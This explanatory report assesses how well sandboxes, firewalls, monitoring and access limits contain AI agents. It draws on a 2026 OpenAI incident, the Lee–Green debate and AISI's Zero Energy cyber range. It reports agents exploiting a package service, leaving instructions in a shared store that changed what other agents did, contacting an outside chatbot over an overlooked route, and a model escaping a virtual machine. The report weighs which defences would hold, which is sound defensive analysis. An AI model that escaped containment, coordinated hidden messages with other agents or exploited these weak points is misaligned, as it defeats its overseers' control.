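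Most of this account comes from OpenAI. Three researchers from the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days in total at the company (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They focused on 7–13 July, after the missed warnings.

### Which containment measures would have helped

Several containment measures would have relied on the package service that had already failed. The judgements below are inferences from OpenAI's account, because nobody has rerun the incident with different safeguards.

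| Measure | Likely effect | Relied on the package service? |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger virtual machine for each agent | Little by itself, because agents would still have reached the service | Yes |
| Dividing work among separate agents | Little, because they could leave messages in the same place | Yes |
| Read-only credentials for each agent | Would have prevented the first message board, though agents later found a way to leave messages without credentials | Partly |
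| A shared risk budget | Little, if the ledger counted the requests as ordinary package downloads | Yes |
| A separate firewall around the service | Could have kept the agents offline after they exploited the service | No |
| Monitoring, with a duty to stop the test | Could have ended the activity before the breach at Hugging Face | No |

The firewall is the best of the containment measures because it would still have worked after the agents took over the service. It would have needed a short list of approved destinations, and it might not have stopped every leak, because some package sites also let users publish files. A cap on requests might also have helped, since the agents sent enough to crash the service, but only if something outside the service enforced it.

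In Multi-CaMeL, text from tools can't reach an agent's planner, so the go-ahead message would not have changed the other agent's decision. But an agent looking for unknown flaws has to change its plan based on what it finds, so this design would have made the test nearly impossible to run.

OpenAI now requires two separate layers of network control for high-risk work, one at the sandbox and another around the wider cluster. These should have a lower β than two settings in one service, though a single administrator could still misconfigure both. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This makes pausing the default when staff are unsure, which is when the response failed on 27 June.

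### Lee, Green and whether limits on access are enough

The journalist Timothy B. Lee argues in Understanding AI that ordinary limits on access will keep most agents under control. Employees need broad permissions because their work varies from day to day, but a company can create a new copy of an agent for each task, put it in a sandbox with only what the task requires, and delete it afterwards. Lee thinks such an agent needs little monitoring.

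He would check the agent's work before using it. Software companies already run automated tests on new code, ask an experienced developer to review it, release it to perhaps 1% of users and roll it back if something breaks. These layers fail in fairly different ways. A subtle fault might get past both the tests and the reviewer, but a limited release still reduces the number of people it affects.

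AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others warned in 2024 that competition could force companies to give up costly human checks. Lee replies that banks and hospitals already accept slow procedures because their mistakes are expensive. A week spent reviewing the plans for a factory adds little delay if the factory takes months to build. He is also less worried about scheming, since companies have long experience limiting what dishonest employees can do.

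One of Lee's readers objected that a sandbox works only if the agent can't hack its way out, and human approval works only if the agent can't persuade people to approve its actions. Lee doesn't expect superintelligence, so the two disagree partly about how capable agents will become.

The incidents of 2026, which happened after Lee wrote, support him in one respect. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during tests that summer, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has similarly found that criminals who use AI exploit no new kinds of weakness, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Ordinary precautions would evidently prevent a lot of harm.

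His claim that a sandboxed agent needs little monitoring looks weaker in light of a recent test. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester who gave GPT-5.6-Cyber the chance to escape from a virtual machine. The model escaped often enough to convince the tester that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent with hacking skills.

The cryptographer Matthew Green weighs other people's arguments in this dispute in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026). His account of the OpenAI incident contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI ignored an early warning and left a publicly known flaw unpatched for weeks, so its failure doesn't prove that a well-run sandbox would fail. However, Green also reports that after OpenAI had spent weeks tightening its controls, an agent used an overlooked network route to contact an outside chatbot, and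 the company paused training again in September.

Green's more general concern is that isolated agents can still influence one another. Willison (2026) quotes him pointing out that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions in a shared package store, which changed what other agents did. Personal agents could do the same through email, Slack or shared documents. Green compares this to a computer worm, in which each hijacked machine infects the next.

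Lee's separate copies would not prevent this, because useful agents have to exchange information with something. A sandbox around each agent limits what it can reach directly, but someone also has to control the places where several agents read and write. The danger resembles the correlated losses in a fleet of purchasing agents, except that here the agents can create the shared trigger themselves.

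### How long a hardened network held

In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated network for testing hacking ability). The range represents a company doing sensitive research. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the institute spent five months designing, building and securing it. A security company helped build it, the NCSC reviewed the design, and nobody planted a way in.

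AISI asked each model to gain administrative control of the research systems and left it to work without human help.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. All twelve runs succeeded, which is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 78%. Even at that rate, the network would be a poor barrier. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

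AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that no model had completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April. Results also changed abruptly from one model to the next. A company that had tested Zero Energy against GPT-5.6 Sol would have seen it hold every time, with no warning that the next model would defeat it every time. Because a successful test of a boundary is weak evidence about newer models, the company has to repeat the test with each one.

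*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that favoured the attackers. AISI had disabled the models' own safeguards, and one of Windows' defences was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. Specialists had spent months securing the network, but a mistake in the router's settings removed an entire layer of defence by letting the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the computers on the outer edge.

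On the other hand, Zero Energy lacked the old equipment and careless users found in most real networks. AISI also expects that larger budgets or human guidance could improve the models' results.

Irregular's earlier *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This doesn't necessarily contradict AISI, because the two organisations used different targets and Zero Energy had the weaknesses described above. AISI's results therefore don't show that every well-built boundary will fail. They are also only indirect evidence about sandboxes, since the models were breaking into a company's network, not out of an isolated machine.

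Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but no people or AI systems to respond to an attack. This is the most important omission for assessing layered safeguards. The median run took 15.4 hours, which would give defenders plenty of time to intervene if they noticed the attack early. The fastest run, however, could start and finish overnight while staff were away.
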